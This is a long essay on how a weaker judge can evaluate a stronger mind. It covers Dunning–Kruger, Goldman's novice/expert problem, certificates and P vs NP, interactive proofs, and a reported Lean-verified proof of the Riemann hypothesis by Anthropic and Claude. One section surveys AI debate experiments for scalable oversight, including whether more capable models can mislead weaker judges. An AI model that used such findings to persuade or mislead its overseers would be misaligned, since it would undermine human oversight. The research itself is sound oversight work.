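Often there is no contest to watch, so the weaker person has to judge the work itself. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested how well people do this in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In their third study, they gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. The bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but guessed that they had scored at about the 61st.

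A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the weakest and strongest quarters back and gave each student five other people's tests to grade. The five tests covered the same range of scores as the whole class, and the graders knew this. The correlation between the grades students gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the strongest students and 0.37 for the weakest.

Everyone then looked at their own test again. The strongest students raised their estimates of their own rank from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual rank, the 89th. They had apparently assumed that other people found the questions as easy as they did. The weakest students didn't lower their estimates, even though the tests they had just seen were better on average than their own. Their average estimate rose to the 65th percentile, a change small enough to be due to chance.

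The tendency of weak performers to overestimate themselves became famous as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but critics have argued that it is a statistical artefact. One team, writing in Fortune (2023), gave 1,154 imaginary people random test scores and random self-assessments. The bottom quarter by score must average about the 12th percentile, but their self-assessments average about the 50th because they are random. These people seem to overrate themselves badly, although the data contain no psychology. If real people also tend to think they are above average, as many studies have found, the result looks very like Kruger and Dunning's.

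In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They gave 151 students and graduates a series of visual puzzles and asked how confident they were after each one. Weak solvers' confidence ratings were a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. But weak solvers were also less confident than strong ones, and their overestimation came almost entirely from their low scores, not from a lack of insight.

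Dunning, in *Dunning Kruger Effect*, replies that calling the pattern a regression effect only renames it, because it doesn't explain why people's estimates follow their performance so loosely. When he and his colleagues corrected for the unreliability of test scores, the overestimation hardly shrank. Offering students $100 for guessing their score exactly didn't reduce it either, and nobody won the money. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people for each test. Their results best fit the theory that weaker performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. But the difference was modest. In their best model for grammar, someone who gets every answer wrong misjudges 45% of them, compared with 35% for someone who gets every answer right.

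Most of this argument is about how people rate themselves, so it matters less here. The grading result doesn't depend on self-ratings, so random self-assessments can't explain it. The result comes from only 36 students, but McIntosh and colleagues, who reject Kruger and Dunning's explanation, also found that weak solvers have less information to use when they judge an answer. Judging work by looking at it seems to take some of the skill needed to produce it. The weakest students missed a lot, but they could still recognize quality to some degree, since 0.37 is well above zero.

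A public record seems to keep people's errors about their own ability fairly small. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who on average thought they deserved ratings 89 points higher than their own. Players with low ratings overestimated most, and a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. Even so, a player rated 1000 who thinks he deserves 1089 still knows that a grandmaster is far better.

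### Preferring arguments one cannot restate

Some older research on moral reasoning suggests that people can prefer better work before they understand it. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from avoiding punishment, through winning approval and keeping the law, to following general principles. In 1969 James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg gave schoolchildren advice about moral dilemmas that was one stage below, one stage above or two stages above each child's own reasoning. The children tended to prefer the more advanced advice. But when they had to put it in their own words, they often turned it into a simpler argument, and they had the most trouble with advice from two stages up. In 1973 Rest reported that high-school students also often liked more advanced arguments that they could not restate accurately.

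If the later stages really are better, these students could recognise good reasoning that was beyond them. But advanced moral arguments also tend to sound grander. Rest worried about this, and his later questionnaire on moral reasoning included impressive-sounding but meaningless sentences to catch people who chose by tone. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that conservative students scored higher on that questionnaire when they answered as a left-wing radical would. So the scores may partly reflect political outlook rather than how advanced someone's reasoning is.

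It is also hard to show that the later stages are better. If a beginner prefers the grandmaster's move to the club player's, the rest of the game may prove him right, but moral arguments have no comparable test. Kohlberg's critics have pointed out that his highest stages are rare outside educated Western groups, and argued that he mistook one culture's values for moral progress. These studies are good evidence that people can be drawn to arguments they don't understand, but much weaker evidence that they are drawn to them because the arguments are good.

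### A novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studies a harder version of the tyro's problem, in which two experts disagree and a novice has to decide which to believe. He assumes that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before choosing. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

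Novices have difficulty judging experts by their arguments, because those arguments rely heavily on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can judge. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick and fluent answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because practised debaters give them too. If the gap between novice and expert is very large, the novice may be unable to tell an answer from a change of subject.

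The agreement of other experts helps only if they are partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Her endorsement makes the claim four times as likely relative to its being false. A second expert who is equally good and fully independent multiplies the odds by four again, making sixteen. In general, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by

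P(second agrees, given that the first endorses and the claim is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first endorses and the claim is false)

A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes will agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence that she is right. The same is true if he follows her only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to follow her when she is wrong. Having a thousand such disciples doesn't change this. A novice can sometimes find out whether two scientists ran separate experiments, even if he couldn't follow either one. Credentials raise a similar problem, because the people who award them tend to approve candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs.

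Signs of bias are easier for a novice to use. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Anyone can find out who paid for a study. A drug-company sponsor gives the novice a reason to trust one expert less, but it doesn't show that the other is more able.

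Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't tell now whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that she has some way of knowing, even if he has no idea what it is. He can also extend his trust to people she has trained or recommends. He can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the car starts.

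Of the five kinds of evidence, track records are the most reliable when the gap in ability is very large, because the novice only has to see what happened. An Elo rating is a track record in numerical form. It works well because every game produces a result that both players accept.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that people who rely on experts lack the experts' reasons, so their trust is at least partly blind. Scientists are often in the same position. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to think the expert has reasons. He seems right, since someone who has watched an astronomer predict twenty eclipses isn't trusting her blindly. But Hardwig is also right that the novice doesn't share her reasons.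 The novice can be justified in accepting her prediction without understanding why it is true.

Some philosophers think Goldman's approach is still too hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices can't settle the experts' dispute for themselves, but argues that trying to assess the experts won't reliably give them a better justified view either. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally learn the experts' track records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

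### Where track records fail

Adults who read Goldman's paper in 2001 are unlikely to see the eclipse of 2130, but they can check astronomers' predictions of earlier eclipses, which use the same methods. Slow outcomes are a serious problem when there are no quicker ones of the same kind. If someone claims to know how a new institution will work in a hundred years, her success at predicting next year's elections may not tell us much about whether she is right.

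Rare outcomes make it hard to separate skill from luck. If a forecaster gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, it would take about 150 questions to have a good chance of telling them from a guesser. At three questions a year, that would take fifty years. Lucky guessers also attract attention. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten such questions, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them will get all ten right. Goldman points out that luck is a much less plausible explanation when there are many possible answers. Guessing probably doesn't explain how a doctor chooses the right medicine from tens of thousands, or how engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

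The hardest cases are those where people disagree about what the outcome was. After a war, historians may argue for decades about whether a general's plan was brilliant or lucky, and often only a historian can follow the argument. Philosophers don't agree on which philosophers were right. A novice in such a field can still find out whom the specialists admire, but the specialists may have been influenced by the same few teachers or fashions.

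In some fields, a novice who can't see any difference between an expert and an ordinary person may be right. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance. That can't be true of every field, because astronomers can predict eclipses.

Even a good record covers only the kinds of questions on which the stronger mind was tested. Hardy could not have learned from Ramanujan's success with continued fractions that Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were wrong, so he needed some way to examine each claim for himself.

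## Why can a weaker mind check an answer it could not have found?

Some claims are much easier to examine than Ramanujan's were. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne, Descartes's correspondent, listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 among the prime numbers, which have no factors except themselves and 1. It is a 21-digit number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and it isn't prime, as the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903):

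2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole presented this to the American Mathematical Society in New York that October. In the well-known version, he never spoke. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard and multiplied the two factors beside it. The answers matched, and he sat down to applause. ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) traces the story to Cole's student Eric Temple Bell. The Mathematical Association of America adds that Bell asked Cole in 1911 how long he had needed to find the factors, and that Cole replied "Three years of Sundays." Bell enjoyed a good story, so the details may be embellished.

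Checking the factors takes much less time than finding them. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one involves 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a careful schoolchild could finish in an afternoon. The child doesn't need to trust Cole or know how he found the factors.

According to PrimePages' *193707721*, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876, without finding any factors, that 2⁶⁷ − 1 wasn't prime. For 27 years mathematicians had good reason to think the number had factors but didn't know what they were. Cole's factors can be checked by multiplying them, which is much easier than going back through the long calculation behind Lucas's result.

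### How theory shortened Cole's search

A beginner can follow much of how Cole found the factors, because theory rules out most candidates. Suppose a prime number q divides 2⁶⁷ − 1. Then 2⁶⁷ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q. By a theorem of Fermat's, 2 to the power q − 1 does too. The exponents that give this remainder are all multiples of the smallest one, f, so f divides both 67 and q − 1. Since 67 is prime, f is either 1 or 67, and it can't be 1, because 2 doesn't leave a remainder of 1. So 67 divides q − 1. Since q is odd, 2 also divides q − 1. Every prime factor therefore has the form 134k + 1. For Cole's smaller factor, k is 1,445,580.

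Trying every odd number in turn would reach that factor after about 97 million divisions. Trying only numbers of the form 134k + 1 would take 1,445,580. Cole used two more facts of this kind, which leave only the forms 1608k + 1 and 1608k + 1207 and reduce the count to 240,930. Those divisions would still take nearly eight years at one a minute for ten hours every Sunday.

Cole searched the numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. He then looked for two squares, a² and b², whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b). Here a is the number halfway between the two factors. Trying every possible a from the smallest upwards would have taken about 369 billion attempts. But Cole had compiled a table of remainders that narrowed the candidates. For example, a had to be a multiple of 8 and leave a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 5. These restrictions left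 48 sequences of candidates, with about 13,400 numbers to try before the right one. One sequence starts at 1,160,932,384 and goes up in steps of 1,323,536,760. After 287 steps it reaches 381,015,982,504, the correct value of a.

Cole doesn't explain how he compiled the table of remainders. The blogger shreevatsa, in *How Cole factored 2^67*, reconstructs the method line by line and finds Cole's paper clear only to readers who already know what it explains. The method probably came from Paul Seelhoff, a German schoolteacher who had found a quick way to produce such remainders. Without a quick method, the work would have been hopeless, because a blind search through two million squares turns up just six usable entries.

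Checking a factorization has always been easy, because it only requires multiplying the factors together, and better theory has kept making the factors easier to find. Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that in 1970 the limit for factoring a hard number was about 20 digits. By 1994 his own method had factored a 129-digit number that, according to a 1970s magazine column, would be safe for 40 quadrillion years.

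### Certificates, P and NP

Computer scientists call evidence that makes an answer easy to check, such as Cole's two factors, a certificate. They measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. School multiplication takes about four times as long when the numbers have twice as many digits. But finding a number's factors by trial division can take ten times as long when the number has just two more digits.

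P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that whenever a certificate is quick to check, there is also a quick way to find the answer.

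The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose your boss at Facebook asks you to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. If someone hands you a list of 300 names, you only have to look up 44,850 pairs to check it. But the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,000 digits, and nobody knows a way to find the right one that is much faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems, including planning the shortest route through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

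If P and NP are different, as most experts believe, no method would quickly solve every case of the Facebook problem, even for a prodigy. A prodigy could still do well on particular cases by using their special features, as Cole did. Whether P equals NP might also matter less in practice than it sounds. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use, and that even if they differ, existing programs may cope well with the cases people care about.

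Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in early December 2026. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof that they differ was not far off. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic version of the claim. That version concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Fortnow already knew about that proof when he made his more pessimistic forecast.

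Factoring may turn out to be easier than it looks. Nobody has proved that it is hard, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is safe only while factoring stays difficult. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Britain's cyber security agency confirmed a new and valid discovery that affects encryption now in use, but wouldn't say which algorithms. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) describes how specialists disagree about RSA. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to assume that it is affected, while the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks RSA will do as a stopgap. In late November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation that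 either of the two AI companies had a fast factoring method. If one does appear, Cole's factors will still be easy to check, but they will no longer be a good example of something hard to find.

A more basic limitation of certificates is that they support only one side of a question. A list of names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but nobody knows of a short document that would prove there is no such group.

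### Arthur questions Merlin

A weak checker can sometimes overcome this by asking questions. In 1985 the computer scientist László Babai described a game between King Arthur, who has ordinary powers of reasoning and a coin to toss, and the wizard Merlin, who can compute anything but may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff published a similar idea in the same year and called it an interactive proof. In such a proof, Merlin must be able to convince Arthur of a true claim nearly always, and no strategy can give him more than a small chance of convincing Arthur of a false one.

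The standard example uses networks of dots and lines. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. To prove that two networks are isomorphic, Merlin can give Arthur the relabelling as a certificate. Proving that they are not is harder, because all but the smallest networks have far too many relabellings for Arthur to rule out one by one.

Take a small case with six dots in each network. In the first, the lines form a single hexagon. In the second, they form two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every dot has two lines attached. Merlin says that the networks are different, and Arthur tests him like this:

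1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. He gives its dots new numbers at random and sends Merlin the resulting list of lines, such as 1–4, 4–2, 2–1, 3–5, 5–6, 6–3.
3. Merlin has to say which network the list came from.

Here Merlin can see that 1, 4 and 2 form a triangle, so he answers "the second". If the two networks are different, he can always work out which one Arthur chose. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even with unlimited intelligence he can only guess. He then has a one-in-two chance of being right each round, so his chance of being right twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

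Arthur can do the same when the networks have thousands of dots and he can't tell them apart himself. Similarly, a colour-blind man can find out whether his friend sees a difference between two balls. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks her which he did. After twenty correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

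The test depends on hiding the coin from Merlin. In Babai's version of the game, Merlin could see every toss, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any interactive proof with hidden coins can be turned into one with visible coins.

### How far questioning can reach

Arthur can use randomness to check much larger claims, including totals he could never add up. Suppose Merlin tells him how many ways there are to make a logical statement true. If the statement is "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the expression over all four combinations of x and y gives the right count, which is 3. Suppose Merlin claims the count is 4.

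Arthur asks Merlin for the total with x left open. The correct reply is x + 1, because there is one way if x is 0 and two if x is 1. But those add up to 3, so Merlin has to lie again. He sends 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3, for a total of 4. Arthur now picks a random number, such as 10, and puts it in for x, even though x was only supposed to be 0 or 1. Merlin's formula gives 21, while the correct one gives 11.

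Merlin now has to defend 21 by giving a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21. He sends 15 − 9y. Arthur picks another random number, say 7, puts it into Merlin's formula, and gets −48. Then he puts x = 10 and y = 7 into the original expression, which he can do without any help, and gets −53. The two results differ, so Arthur knows Merlin has lied.

This works because the honest replies here are all straight lines, so Arthur accepts only straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. Merlin can get back to the truth only if Arthur happens to pick the crossing point. If Arthur chooses from the numbers 0 to 100, Merlin's chance of escaping over both rounds is less than 2%, and a wider range makes it smaller. With a hundred letters instead of two, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations to add up, but Arthur needs only a hundred rounds. (The replies may be curves, which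 can cross a few more times, so he chooses from a larger range.)

Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented this method in 1989. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for the problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most experts think, much more. So a checker who can flip a coin can get reliable answers from someone he has no reason to trust, even to problems that might take him longer than the age of the universe to solve. Because the two classes are equal, no such conversation with a single Merlin can settle a problem outside PSPACE.

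### Proofs that convey nothing else

Arthur learns very little from these conversations except that Merlin is right. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made this precise in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). They called a proof zero-knowledge if Arthur could have written a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without Merlin. Anything he can work out after the real conversation, he could also have worked out from his imitation, so he learns nothing except that the claim is true.

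In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a zero-knowledge proof about colouring maps. Merlin claims that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In private, he swaps the three colours around at random, colours the map and covers every country. Arthur points to one border, and Merlin uncovers the two countries on either side. If they match, Arthur has caught him. Otherwise, Merlin covers them, swaps the colours around again and lets Arthur choose another border.

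If the map can't be coloured, every attempt has at least one wrong border. On a map with 100 borders, Merlin then has at most a 99% chance of surviving each round, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 1,400 rounds. But Arthur sees only two different colours picked at random in each round, and he could have picked those himself. The three authors showed that, given secure encryption, every claim with a certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. So Cole could in principle have convinced his audience that he had the factors without revealing them.

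At the end Arthur can be practically certain that three colours are enough, but he can't colour the map. He can't convince anyone else either, because he could have made up the record of the conversation himself. By Alison Hills's test, he also doesn't understand why the claim is true, because he couldn't tell whether three colours would still be enough if someone added another border to the map.

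This is a strict proof that someone can be sure of a result without understanding why it holds. Checking can still teach people more than whether an answer is right. A student who works through an ordinary proof line by line often learns a lot from it, and someone who has multiplied Cole's factors can go on to use them. Merlin's proof conveys nothing beyond the fact that the result is true because its designers deliberately made it that way.

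### Where checking runs out

Arthur follows his instructions perfectly, but real checkers make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces him with a fallible person questioning an AI language model. In its example, a conference organiser looks for clashes in the model's schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If the schedule breaks any of its J requirements, each check has at least a 1 in J chance of exposing the fault, whatever the model says in its defence. But each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser misreads one check in fifty, a perfect schedule has only about a two-in-three chance of passing twenty checks.

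Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be more reliable than one big check for the same effort, provided that splitting the task makes each check sufficiently easier. They also stress that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't meet that standard, even if the explanation sounds helpful.

Other answers are hard to check because, as far as anyone knows, they have no short certificate. The master's queen sacrifice was easy to check, but suppose she instead announces mate in ten moves, and her opponent has thirty possible replies each time. A full proof has to cover 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, lines of play. To show that a move is the best, she would also have to prove that no other move is better.

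Theory suggests this is no accident. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess on boards of any size, working out who wins takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. If winning positions always had short certificates, every problem of that difficulty would be in NP, which hardly anyone believes. Questioning could help more if the rules limit the length of a game to some fixed power of the board's size. The problem then falls within PSPACE, so Merlin could convince Arthur that a move wins, but he would need to have solved the game. Today's chess programs are far stronger than any person but still can't solve the game from most positions, so a program that recommends a quiet sacrifice often can't prove that the move wins.

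Arthur also cannot check answers to questions that have no agreed test, where track records fail too. He catches Merlin only because the final step is to put two numbers into an expression and calculate the result.

Even with a perfect test, the checker has to ask the right question. If the audience in New York had asked Cole for two whole numbers whose product is 2⁶⁷ − 1, he could have answered "1 and 2⁶⁷ − 1" and passed the check. That mistake in the question is easy to spot, but many similar mistakes can go unnoticed in a long technical specification, even when a computer has checked the proof.

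### When weak judges hear strong debaters

AI researchers have tried to extend this kind of questioning to ordinary language. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. They showed that in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with Arthur's limited powers could settle any question in PSPACE.

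In the best-known early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Compared with having no help, hearing a debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for weaker models and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But the debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges may have benefited mainly from seeing the relevant passages. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate helped much less when the judges already had all the information and were just less able than the debaters.

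*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that in its debates, judges with greater general ability did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging for weak judges, but the result comes from one set of questions about common misconceptions and assumes that both debaters try to win.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who began with opinions. The topics were technical and unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single adviser argued for one answer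 and that answer was wrong half the time.

Random guessing would score 50%, so 57.6% is still a modest result. But the judges had some sense of when they were right. Among those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, three-quarters had chosen the true statement.

Weaker AI judges were less consistent. In the tests by Carro and colleagues that gave the judges no prior opinion, hearing a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%.

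Very weak judges may find two experts easier to follow when they work toward agreement than when they argue. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a format in which the two advisers try to settle their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative format, while two stronger ones did about 3% worse. However, two advisers can agree on something false, and a judge who can't follow their reasoning would have no way to notice.

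Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, come closest to explaining why results vary so much. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Some judges heard only a stronger model defend its answer, while others also heard a second stronger model say whether it agreed and why. Adding this critic raised the judges' scores by between 7 and 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of models, and made no real difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the scores.

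In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings, but it fits the theory well. A critic who thinks a program is faulty can name an input that makes it fail, which is a certificate that the program is wrong. The judge can work through that input even if he could never have written the program or found the fault. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges tended to take the critic's objections as testimony without testing them, much like Goldman's novice choosing between two experts.

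## What is missing when a proof is checked but nobody understands it?

Decades before AI systems could write a proof too long for anyone to read, mathematicians had to deal with one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered one with the fewest countries. Such a map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. But none of those arrangements can occur in it, so no map needs a fifth colour.

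The easiest arrangement to rule out is a country with only three neighbours. Merging it with one of them gives a map with one country fewer, so four colours are enough. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it. Most of the other arrangements are far more complicated, and Appel and Haken needed over a thousand hours of computer time to rule them out.

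In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof changed what mathematical knowledge is. A mathematician can look over a traditional proof from beginning to end, but nobody could do that here. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them called Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way and then starts to announce results whose proofs, he says, are too long to write out. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was much the same, except that people have good evidence computers are reliable. But this evidence comes from experience with machines, so anyone who counts the four-colour theorem as proved has let something like experiment into mathematics.

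Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. He thought the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change what a proof is. He seems right, since someone who multiplies Cole's two factors by hand also relies on ink, paper and memory, and nobody thinks that makes the answer experimental. The four-colour proof also takes less trust now, because by 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had put all of it into a form that a small, general-purpose program could check.

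Neither philosopher was mainly concerned with what many mathematicians disliked about the proof. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose mostly because people also wanted to understand the theorem, not because they doubted it was true. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his measure of success in mathematics: "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

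Thurston had learned this from his own career. In the early 1970s he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was solving all its open problems. Thurston thought there was still plenty to do, but that he had published his results without passing on the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought.

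Before computers could check proofs, mathematicians usually couldn't confirm a proof they didn't understand. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem about whole numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) says it was more than 500 pages long and that nearly all mathematicians found it impossible to follow. Years later, two mathematicians translated large parts of it into familiar terms and reported a gap that one of them called unfixable. Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand his work. The two sides had no way to settle the dispute, because the only way to check the proof was to understand it.

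### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is always less than

√x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a million, this comes to about 550. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and most mathematicians came to believe it, but nobody could prove it for 167 years.

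On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files instead of a paper with the argument, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013. Lean treats each statement as a type of object, just as "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove B with this procedure, an author has to supply a proof of A. If he supplies anything else, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step.

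A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final checking. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. This matters because AI proofs can be wrong. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model that October and withdrew three the next day. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that Lean had checked the main results of only about 42% of the manuscripts.

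The kernel can have faults too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that Lean has had bugs, like any software. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

No kernel can tell whether the statement at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, people had written that statement before Alpöge started. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It concerns Riemann's zeta function, which begins as the sum

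ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. In words, the statement says that if ζ(s) is zero, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The negative even numbers are zeros that Riemann already knew about, and the function has no true value at 1.) So people had to read one sentence and the definitions behind it, and could leave the seventeen million lines to the computer.

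The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November. They confirmed that all the files compiled, that the statement was the right one and that the proof used no unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets an author fill a gap with a placeholder, but the placeholder then appears in the list of axioms, so his check rules out gaps of this kind. The five theorems include a generalised hypothesis about a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

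Sutherland also ran independent checkers. HeadTopics reports that one took about 28 minutes and another just over three. A third hit its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them once he raised the limit. A person looking at one line a second for eight hours a day would need 603 days to see every line.

A much shorter proof appeared within a week. On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new versions of the same theorems. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors. Sutherland's checks succeeded too.

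### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a similar but easier problem.

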